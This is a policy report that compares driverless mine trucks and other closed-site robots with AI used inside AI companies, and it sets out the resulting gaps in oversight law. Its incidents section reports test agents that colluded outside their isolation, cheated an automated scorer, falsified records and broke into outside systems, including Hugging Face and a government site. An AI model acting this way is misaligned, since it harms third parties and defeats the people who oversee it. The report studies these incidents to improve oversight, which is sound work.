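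But permits don't account for most of the delay between driverless mine trucks and robotaxis. Arizona welcomed self-driving cars from 2015 and expressly allowed cars without drivers in March 2018, but Waymo didn't open its service to the general public until two and a half years later. In the meantime, it was still expanding the area and conditions in which its cars could drive, and the pandemic interrupted its work in 2020. For the first robotaxi service, at least, technical difficulty was probably a bigger obstacle than the law.

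Aviation law covers the air above a mine as well as the air above a village, so staying over private land gives a drone company much less legal relief than it gives an operator of ground vehicles. In this case, private sites did not have their usual lead. Zipline flew over the Rwandan countryside before Airobotics had permission to fly without pilots at industrial sites. This is only one case, and Rwanda had special reasons to approve the flights, since the drones brought blood to hospitals that were hard to reach by road. Still, it suggests that exemption from road law gives machines on private land a modest head start.

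### Do companies choose closed sites to avoid scrutiny?

Control over the site, a single payer, trained staff and exemption from road law all make autonomous work easier. Less public attention could also let a company survive accidents that would stop it elsewhere. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after its 2023 accident in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. BHP, however, automated more of its mines after the 2019 collision at Jimblebar.

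The comparison overstates the effect of attention, because the San Francisco accident seriously injured a person, while the mine collision damaged only trucks. Cruise's false report also counted against the company. But even a harmless collision between two robotaxis would probably have drawn cameras, whereas no outsider could film the one at the mine.

A company can benefit from the low attention a private site receives without having chosen the site for that reason. Evidence of a deliberate choice might be an internal document listing secrecy as a reason, or a company moving a machine indoors when a reporting rule came into force. There appears to be no public evidence of either for the machines in the table, but this is only weak reassurance, since a company with that motive would be unlikely to disclose it.

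The closest case is Uber's test of self-driving cars on public streets in San Francisco. Uber began the test in December 2016 without the state permit, which would have required it to report crashes and each time a person had to take over. It argued that it needed no permit because a person was monitoring each car. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. This is some evidence that companies will move to avoid a permit and its reporting requirements, but Uber moved to other public roads rather than a closed site.

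Companies on public roads also withhold some data. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) notes that Waymo does not disclose how many vehicles it has in each city, and Hubbard found that the number of trips in each neighbourhood was withheld from the California data. Yet the same data included 201 collisions in three months, or 6.0 per million miles, counting even the slightest contact. Publishing these numbers has not stopped Waymo from growing, and its rides in the state rose 50% in the year to September 2026.

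Some companies also use private land to attract attention. Zelos, the largest Chinese manufacturer of delivery vans, opened a demonstration centre at the port of Antwerp-Bruges in Belgium in September 2026 and invited government officials and regulators. It plans to test its vans on transfers within the port and industrial sites, according to Monika (2026) in *Zelos opens RoboVan experience center at Port of Antwerp-Bruges*. Zelos already had about 25,000 vans in China, many of them working on public roads, so it moved from public roads to an industrial site, the opposite of the predicted order.

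Most of the private starts can therefore be explained by the work being easier on closed sites, without assuming that companies wanted secrecy. If companies chose these sites because the work is easier there, a government could require more reporting without losing much investment. The same requirement might drive companies elsewhere if they had chosen the sites to hide failures.

### How often do closed sites come first?

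On a first count, closed sites lead public places by five cases to three in the table. Laplace's rule, which gave an estimate of two thirds from mining's single success, gives (5 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 60%, for these eight cases. The central 90% interval runs from about 35% to 83%.

The estimate depends on which cases one includes. Factories without staff arguably should not count, because nobody could have opened one in a public place first. One could also add driverless trains, which started in private if the Ohio railway counts, and household robots, which started in public. Households could buy robotic lawnmowers from the mid-1990s and robotic vacuum cleaners from about 2001, so anyone could see how they failed.

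| Cases | Closed site first | Estimated rate | Central 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight in the table | 5 of 8 | 60% | 35–83% |
| Without factories | 4 of 7 | 56% | 29–81% |
| Without factories, plus trains and household robots | 5 of 9 | 55% | 30–78% |
| Without factories, with all road vehicles as one kind | 3 of 4 | 67% | 34–92% |
| Only machines that rely largely on machine learning | 1 of 3 | 40% | 10–75% |

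How robotaxis are classified makes the biggest difference. They count as starting in public if they are treated as a new kind of machine, but as part of a private-first case if they are treated as the later, public stage of a technology that began with driverless vehicles in Rotterdam. The fourth row takes the second view and combines mine trucks, terminal vehicles, delivery vehicles and robotaxis. Both choices are reasonable, though a robotaxi and a 1993 terminal vehicle share little technology.

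The last row is the most relevant to AI and also the least certain. It includes Google's cooling system, which started on closed sites, and robotaxis and delivery robots, which did not. Pony.ai's filing describes using reinforcement learning in simulation to let its driving software practise in varied and complex traffic. A haul truck on a reserved road faces hardly any of that traffic. The row has only three cases, so adding a fourth that started on a private site would raise the estimate from 40% to 50%.

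The answer also depends on what counts as "first". Codelco, the Chilean state copper company, began using semi-autonomous underground loaders in 2004, according to Singh, so mining's start date could be four years earlier if machines that are partly remote-controlled count. A minimum lead also matters. Kodiak, an American company, began hauling sand with driverless trucks on private roads in the Texas oilfields around the beginning of 2025, and its competitor Aurora started driverless deliveries on a Texas highway about four months later. If heavy road trucks were a separate case, the six-month test would make this a tie, even though the private site came first.

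The result for road vehicles would reverse if we counted the first fleet of 10,000 instead of the first machine. China's delivery vans reached that number in about 2024 and robotaxis in 2026, but driverless mine trucks have not reached it yet. Neolix alone had deployed more than 21,000 vans in over 15 countries, according to AutoTechInsight's *Neolix eyes European retail market with autonomous delivery vehicle*. The first machine matters most to a regulator worried about the earliest failures, but the first large fleet matters more for the total number of people at risk.

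These counts also suffer from selection bias, since the result depends partly on how the cases were found. A list of industrial machines will contain many private starts because industry works on private land. The opposite bias is also possible, because histories may omit a machine that worked inside a factory for years, while newspapers covered the first robotaxis closely. It would be better to choose the list before looking up any dates, for example by taking every category in an old catalogue of robots, though failed private machines would still be harder to find than failed public ones.

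The cases are also correlated. Terminal vehicles, warehouse robots and mine trucks all carry loads over known routes for owners who want to save labour, so success in one makes success in the others more likely. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent cases is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of cases and ρ is the average correlation between them. For the seven cases without factories, a correlation of 0.3 gives 7/2.8, or 2.5. The true correlation is unknown, but at 0.3 the seven cases provide about as much information as two or three independent ones, and adding driverless drills or dozers would hardly improve the estimate.

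## Does the mining pattern apply to general-purpose AI?

Most of the machines that began work on closed sites do a single job, while general-purpose AI can attempt many. It might also start in closed settings, either as robots in factories and warehouses or as software agents that AI companies run on their own computer systems. Few humanoid robots seem to work independently enough yet to test the forecast. AI companies use their newest models before anyone else can, but in the known cases mostly by only weeks or a few months, and coding agents reached customers early.

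### Humanoid robots at work

A humanoid robot has arms and usually legs, so it can in principle use tools and workspaces built for people. Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three estimates: Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives another industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China, or 97% of the world's total, which implies about 41,000 worldwide. The counts may differ because the organizations have different rules for whether a robot on wheels is a humanoid, or whether a delivery to a distributor is a shipment.

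This uncertainty also makes forecasts hard to judge. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's full-year 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). The highest and lowest counts for just six months differ by as much as that revision.

Shipment counts are also a poor measure of how many robots are doing useful work. The industry report that Tao and Zhang describe claims that the sector has moved from small trials to routine deployment. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes manufacturers putting robots to work on trial factory lines. Executives at AgiBot call 2026 the first year of large-scale deployment, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). They have a commercial interest in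 that claim, since AgiBot and its rival Unitree sell about three-quarters of the world's humanoids.

Many of the buyers are research and education customers rather than factories. Unitree reported in its listing prospectus that these customers brought in nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial customers about 9%. If industrial customers took a tenth of all humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, they received between 2,000 and 4,000. The true number could be much higher, because one company's revenue in 2025 is a poor guide to the whole market in 2026. Yu (2026) also reports in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* that industrial use is growing.

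The American company Figure published one of the more detailed accounts of humanoid robots in a factory. Its robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for eleven months up to November 2025 and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. A driverless haul truck works that many hours in eleven weeks. Another American company, Agility Robotics, has had robots carrying plastic boxes in a Georgia warehouse since June 2024, in an area separated from people, much like a mine's autonomous zone. In January 2026 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company's factories were not yet using its Optimus robots in any material way.

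It is difficult to tell how much these robots do without remote help. California's data show how often Waymo's cars stop for remote help, but no comparable public figure exists for humanoids. Figure's target at BMW was zero human interventions per shift, but it did not publish the actual number. The company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025 and planned to have remote staff guide it through chores it had not learned.

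Outsiders learn about safety problems in these robots partly by chance. In November 2025 Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had fired him for poor performance. Unitree's robots are easier to investigate because anyone can buy one, whereas few researchers could buy a haul truck. In 2025 independent researchers examined some Unitree robots and published details of a security flaw that could let an attacker take control of them.

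Humanoids are therefore weak evidence that new technologies start on closed sites. They went to universities, shows and factories at about the same time, and a robot that needs frequent remote help does not meet this report's definition of high autonomy. They may still support the forecast if the first ones to work whole shifts unaided do so in factories. That seems likely, because it is much easier to keep people away from a robot in a factory than in a shop.

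### The argument that AI will start inside AI companies

An AI company can use a new model internally as soon as training ends, without selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that develop them, and that this internal deployment appears to be ungoverned.

The argument depends on what companies use the models for. The most valuable internal use is probably AI research, because a model that speeds up research helps the company build the next one sooner, which speeds up research further. The company may then gain more by keeping its best model for research than by selling access to it. In that case, the gap between the company's best model and what the public has seen would widen, and outsiders would have little way of noticing.

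*AI Behind Closed Doors* focuses on two dangers. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could influence the design of later systems and escape human control. A small group could also use an advanced internal system to gain great power without outside checks.

The research organisation METR had made a related point three months earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Many AI companies' safety policies concentrated on tests before public release, like crash tests for cars. METR objected that such tests suit products whose main risk is to the customer. Before an AI model has customers, a thief can steal it, an employee can misuse it, and the model itself can take harmful actions.

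A model almost inevitably runs inside the company first, so the important question is whether companies will hold back their best models for a long time. They have a strong reason to release them, because an AI company can sell a model to millions of customers while its own researchers use it. A mining company can't easily rent out its haul trucks to the public in the same way. Waiting also gives competitors time to release something as good. Internal use would have to be very valuable to outweigh the lost sales, although computing capacity is limited and chips that serve customers can't be used for research at the same time.

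### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

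The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. The test's developers estimate that they accidentally made 30–40% of its tasks impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer and recruited other agents to help. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but over 90% of those already active on the message board quickly joined in.

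About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI, it had trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few of its staff used the model. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off so that the test would measure its full ability.

OpenAI had several signs of trouble before its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the company shut down the software that agents were using to communicate, and it resumed hacking tests two days later. Hugging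 Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI's own investigation, and the company publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from the company's own records in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was real. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant ones, which came to light while staff were assembling transcripts for METR.

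A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

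In one case, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic测试中的AI智能体擅自访问政府网站、提交虚假表单，公司已向白宫汇报* (2026). The copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake, and the model then submitted the form on the official site. Philadelphia's police also said that on 18 July Anthropic's technology had sent them a false tip about an unsolved killing. They had treated it as spam and learned where it came from only in October.

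METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, so such incidents were not confined to one badly run laboratory. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found weaknesses in the system OpenAI was using in July to watch for misbehaviour by its internal agents.

The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can act with great autonomy inside AI companies and that their developers may be slow to notice. They are weaker evidence about where AI starts work, because most happened during tests, which do not count as first operation.

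### How long do companies keep models to themselves?

AI companies seldom publish the date when staff began using a model, so the table uses the earliest dates available. Several of these mark testing or the end of training, not routine work. The table also includes Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and edit software.

| Model or tool | Earliest known internal date | Release | Known gap |
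|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, training finished | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Code | About November 2024, staff use | February 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026, early version in a test | 5 February 2026 | Days to 5 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, staff use | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 July 2026, a related model in a test | About September 2026 | 6 weeks or more |
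| OpenAI's research model | June 2026, in a test | None intended | No release |

Only GPT-4's gap exceeds the six months the forecast requires, and GPT-4 was not highly autonomous. The newer gaps could all be longer than they look, since internal work may have begun before the first public date. The companies disclosed the dates for Opus 4.6 and Astra only because they were explaining security incidents. The Astra date is also for a closely related model whose final training differed from that of the released model.

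Developers keep some models internal for much longer. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. It never intended its 2026 research model for customers. A table of released models will omit most systems like these, which are the main concern of *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

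Even a short lead can matter when models improve quickly. METR estimates that, for models released since 2024, the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a company six weeks ahead would have agents that can handle tasks about 27% longer than the public's agents can, which would be hard to notice from outside. With a six-month lead, the tasks would be 2.8 times as long, which could mean completing most of a working week's work instead of a day's.

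### AI that started in public

The early public release of chatbots is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a chatbot that answers one message at a time is not highly autonomous. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone with an account in November 2022, when few companies had worked out how to use such a system. Users found many of its faults and posted them online.

Coding agents are a better test because they can work for hours without someone approving each step. The start-up Cognition showed its agent Devin to the public in March 2024 and gave some customers access. Anthropic released Claude Code about three months after its staff had adopted it, and OpenAI released an agent called Codex in May 2025. The early versions needed frequent correction and often asked permission before changing anything. The agents became highly autonomous over the following year or so, while customers were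 using them and outside researchers could test them.

Coding agents count as having started in public under the six-month rule. Together with the three earlier machines that rely largely on machine learning, that makes one closed start in four. Laplace's rule then gives an estimated rate of closed starts of (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%, down from 40% without coding agents, with a central 90% interval from about 8% to 66%. This is still very little evidence, but it counts against the forecast.

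Someone who expects AI to start on closed sites could reply that each new generation should count separately. An agent that can run a research project for a month is arguably a different kind of system from one that fixes a bug in an hour, even if both write code. On that view, nearly every generation starts inside an AI company, and the only question is whether internal use begins at least six months before outside use. Most known leads so far have been shorter. The forecast would be much more plausible if companies began to keep whole generations for internal research, as OpenAI did on a small scale with its research model.

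### Where mining is a useful guide

Mining is most useful as a guide to how people behave around autonomous systems and how much outsiders can find out. At both OpenAI and Wilpinjong, the information was available, but nobody with the authority to act understood it in time. OpenAI's staff saw the message board weeks before the attack but did not grasp its importance, and the supervisor at Wilpinjong had the dozer's camera pictures on screen but missed the collision.

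Anthropic's tests also went wrong in a similar way to the incident at Jimblebar, where a turning loop was unmarked. The models' instructions described an isolated simulation, but the models were connected to the real internet. The underlying mistake in both cases was a false description of the site, although a better driver at Jimblebar or a more cautious model at Anthropic might have avoided the harm.

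Owners of closed sites may also leave out protections they would use elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. It had a good reason to switch some of them off, since testing with them on would understate what the model can do. But the test then needed stronger barriers around it than it had. Wilpinjong's owner likewise decided against collision avoidance equipment until after an accident.

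As in mining, the operator largely decides what outsiders learn. OpenAI chose to invite the three researchers, decided which dates they could investigate, excluded the adequacy of its safeguards from the investigation, and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues still received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and "thought", and time with nine of the company's researchers. No mining company appears to have given outsiders comparable access to the records of a haul truck accident.

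### Where the comparison fails

Mine trucks started on private land mainly because an owner can rebuild the site around the machine. That reason does not apply to software. An AI company's computer systems are not especially simple, and a coding agent that works there will usually work on a customer's systems too. AI companies may still use their AI internally first, for secrecy, for safety testing or to speed up their research, but they could change their minds about any of these in a week. A mining company would need many years of technical progress before its trucks could drive through a town.

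A haul truck also cannot, in practice, leave the pit. When a drill rig drove past its boundary in Western Australia in 2018, it endangered people a few metres away, and the control room stopped it. But an AI agent with a network connection can reach organisations that never agreed to take part. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

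Cutting an agent's internet connection solves much of this problem but makes the agent less useful. Anthropic stopped live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That is practical for a test, but an agent that orders parts, answers customers or installs software has to reach other computers, whereas a mining truck can do its whole job inside the mine because all the ore is there.

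Failures can also become more public when AI agents escape. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. No outsider could have detected and announced the collision between two trucks in the rain at Jimblebar. But a victim may notice nothing or, like the police in Philadelphia, notice a problem without learning its cause. An AI company's worst failures are therefore less likely than a mine's to stay secret, though its minor ones may be even harder to see.

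A driverless truck stops when it cannot continue, whereas OpenAI's research model kept looking for other ways to finish impossible tasks. Persistence is valuable in an agent that has to work for days without help, so companies have a commercial reason to train for it. Engineers could make agents stop and ask more often, but an agent that stopped at every difficulty would no longer be highly autonomous.

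A truck's single task also makes its dangers easier to list. It can hit something, slide, catch fire or move while someone is boarding it, and engineers can consider each of these at every road and dump. A general-purpose agent's dangers are harder to list because it may write a report and then manage a server. OpenAI's agents used a package store, a service for installing software, to send one another messages. A risk assessment of that service would probably have covered faulty software and stolen passwords, but it seems unlikely that many assessors in 2025 would have considered 1,200 agents using it as a message board.

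Mines change slowly enough for regulators to learn from accidents, even when an official report takes 17 months, as WorkSafe WA's did after the boarding near miss. If a report on an AI accident took as long and came out in December 2026, it would describe a model from before GPT-5. Its general lessons might still hold, but its findings about what the model could do would be badly out of date.

AI systems also spread far more quickly. The world took 18 years to reach several thousand driverless haul trucks, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and a trick that one copy finds can reach the others in minutes. Truck fleets have a milder form of this problem. Five trucks in British Columbia drove over the same rock, for example, but each truck is expensive and somebody eventually notices the damage.

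Finally, a truck accident leaves dents, skid marks and witnesses, while an agent's actions may leave only logs. These logs can be much more informative than wreckage because they often include the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents have left a great deal of such evidence, but warns that it is useful only as long as agents cannot tamper with it.

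Some AI agents have already falsified records of their actions on a small scale, which a haul truck does not do, though its recorder may be faulty. Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. The falsifications found were short and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out others that were better hidden.

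There are also too many logs for people to read. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, one person reading day and night would need more than 900 years. Anthropic filtered the transcripts automatically, had Claude review the remaining 9.2 million, and found no further cases as serious as the first four. OpenAI's researchers also had to rely on AI to read most of their material, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. They did not catch it lying about what the agents had done, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

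## What oversight gaps arise when autonomy starts on private sites?

Under most safety law, a company must report a failure only if it hurts somebody, and an autonomous system on a closed site can fail many times before it hurts anyone. The mining record shows seven other gaps that can keep early failures from regulators, other operators and the public. Three laws could close these gaps for AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of very large AI models, including models they use only internally. The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of AI, and the EU's new Machinery Regulation will cover robots and other machines.

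| Gap | Does current law close it for AI? |
|---|---|
| Only injuries trigger a report | Partly: California also covers some deception by models |
| Records do not show autonomy | Partly: California asks about internal use |
| Nobody publishes hours of use | No |
| Reports come out late or without names | No |
| Software changes without a new approval | Mostly not |
| Rules arrive years after the machines | Partly: some EU rules are due in 2027 and 2028 |
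| Lessons stay in one industry or country | Mostly not |
| Companies cite closed-site records to enter public places | Mostly not |

### Fewer injuries, fewer reports

Removing a truck's driver removes most of the injury reports, because the driver was the person most likely to get hurt. At Jimblebar, 24% of the incidents with driven trucks injured someone, compared with 0.7% of those with driverless trucks. A regulator who received reports only of incidents that injured someone would have missed 99% of the driverless incidents, including all the slides on wet roads. If a driverless truck slid into a water cart and killed the cart's driver, the regulator would have no record of the earlier slides that could have justified a lower speed limit.

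American workplace law has the same gap outside mining. Employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about a death within eight hours, and about a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye within 24. Those with more than ten employees must also keep a log of lesser injuries, unless they are in an exempt low-hazard industry. But if a factory robot breaks through its barrier and hits an empty forklift, the employer does not have to report it. OSHA has no specific standard for robots and relies largely on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

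SB 53 goes a little further. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: injury or death from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), injury or death from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

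When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they injured no one and presumably did far less than $1 billion in damage. The attack was therefore reportable only if it met the conditions for deception. Whether it did is arguable, since the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property, but it still requires some harm. Neither law requires a developer to report an agent just because it escaped its test environment.

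SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build very capable models with fewer operations than that. Reporting incidents involving models below the threshold is voluntary.

### What the forms leave out

Even when an accident is reported, it may be hard to tell later that the machine was driverless. OSHA's injury form asks what object or substance harmed the worker, so an employer can write "forklift" without mentioning that nobody was driving it. The American mine injury form also has no field for whether a machine was driverless. If driverless forklifts started to injure twice as many people, an analyst would have to read thousands of descriptions to notice, and would still miss cases where employers left the detail out.

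Each incident report under SB 53 must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That will let California separate failures inside AI companies from failures among their customers. The reports do not have to state whether a person was approving the model's actions, although including that would take almost no extra work.

Missing data on hours of use is a bigger problem, as it is with haul trucks. For AI agents, the incident rate also depends heavily on which kinds of use one counts. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three of its four serious cases, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later searched 481 million transcripts of all kinds, which puts the rate for all four cases at one per 120 million. Both figures are correct, but a company that published only the second would make its hacking tests look about 2,500 times safer than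 they were.

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish how much its agents work. A useful minimum would be to publish the hours agents work without approval and the number of times they act on computers outside the company, with separate figures for tests and ordinary work.

### When does the public find out?

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic did not find one of its four cases until seven months after it happened. If that case had been reportable, Anthropic would have had another 15 days to report it.

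The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public can't obtain them under the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of combined, anonymous information. An incident that happens just after one summary may not appear until the next. METR estimates that, at the recent rate of progress, the tasks agents can complete become about eight times as long in a year, so readers would be learning about a much weaker system than the one in use.

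California's legislators justified the secrecy by saying that details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed security flaw for a few weeks, but a poor one to withhold the developer's name permanently.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that SB 53 also requires a large developer's published safety framework to cover models that only its employees use, including the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. The developer must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. No mining regulator appears to receive anything similar for driverless trucks. But these summaries are confidential as well, so outsiders can read a developer's plans but not its findings.

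### Changes after approval

A regulator approves a system as it is at the time, but a later update can change its behaviour without anyone nearby noticing. A similar problem developed more slowly at Wilpinjong, where the mine went from one semi-autonomous dozer to four without reconsidering whether one supervisor could watch them all.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to assess a machine before selling it or putting it to use. This rule also covers companies that build machines for their own use, such as a factory owner that designs its own robots. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but the term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that call for certain kinds of extra protection.

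A manufacturer that always intended to send its robots new software can therefore argue that no update is a substantial modification. Its original assessment should have covered those updates, which is realistic for a new speed limit but much harder for behaviour the robot has not yet learned.

Authorities may ask for a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. This is stronger than British Columbia's approach, which lets companies withhold proprietary details. But the regulation defines source code as software that is "understandable to humans", and a neural network consists largely of numbers that nobody can read in that way, so an inspector who wants to know how a learned system behaves will have to test it.

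SB 53 has a simpler loophole. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. A company can therefore update a model every week without publishing a report if only its own staff use it.

### Rules that arrive late

Western Australia went seven years without a code for driverless trucks. EU lawmakers tried to avoid a similar delay with AI, but they have postponed some of their main requirements. Obligations for high-risk AI, such as systems for hiring people or running critical infrastructure, were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

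The law firm Cooley explains that a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to leave a design unchanged, even if accidents show that it needs improving.

Machines follow a different timetable because lawmakers took them out of most of the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. It sets requirements for autonomous mobile machines, and an outside body must assess machines that rely on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function. Such machines must also keep data about their safety-related decisions for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance.

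*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including serious-incident reporting, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months, then, new autonomous machines in Europe will have to meet the new machinery rules but not the added AI requirements.

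The 2026 changes also narrow the definition of a safety component. AI that only automates work or improves performance no longer counts as having a safety function. A component still counts if its failure would endanger people, so AI that steers a haul truck should be covered. Coverage is less certain for AI that only chooses the truck's route around an excavator, although trucks at Jimblebar surprised dozer operators when the control system switched the trucks' lane.

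Canadian Mining Journal points out that existing regulations that refer to drivers may not apply directly to driverless vehicles. If the law requires a driver to slow down in heavy rain, it may be unclear who has that duty when the truck drives itself.

### Does the AI Act apply inside an AI company?

In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) says it is an open question whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, but reads the Act as often covering such models. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which can include supplying the system for its own use.

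The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo interprets this exemption as ending when staff begin to use the system for real work. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo takes this to exclude research aimed at improving products, so a model trained to help scientists study deception would be exempt, but an internal agent that makes the company's chips run more efficiently would not.

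The boundary is blurry in practice because a training method that begins as pure science may end up in the next commercial model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also identifies AI research as the most concerning internal use. The Act applies only if someone uses the system or its output in the EU, so a company that keeps both inside an American office can also argue that it is exempt.

The Commission may soon test these arguments. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, its AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their agents' attacks insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027 and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc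 (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt this because both companies were running tests.

OpenAI's argument for the exemption would be strongest for its research model, which was never on the market. The argument looks weaker for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, since customers could already use that model. If the companies win on both points, the Act will hardly apply to the tests in which the most serious known incidents of 2026 occurred.

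### Lessons that do not travel

A driverless truck reversed into another machine after its connection returned at Christmas Creek in Western Australia in 2019, and the same thing happened at Goonyella in Queensland in 2023. The two mines had different regulators, and neither had a routine way to make sure that mines elsewhere acted on the lesson, although better sharing of the lesson might not have prevented the second collision. Designers of warehouse robots have even less reason than mine operators to read Australian mining bulletins, but a robot that restarts when its network returns can hurt a worker in the same way.

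The Machinery Regulation provides for pooling such experience, but slowly. Every five years, EU governments must send the Commission data on accidents and serious near misses involving certain categories of machine. The first data were due in July 2025 and the next are due in July 2030, so a near miss in August 2025 could take almost five years to reach the Commission by this route. The EU does have faster alert systems for dangerous products.

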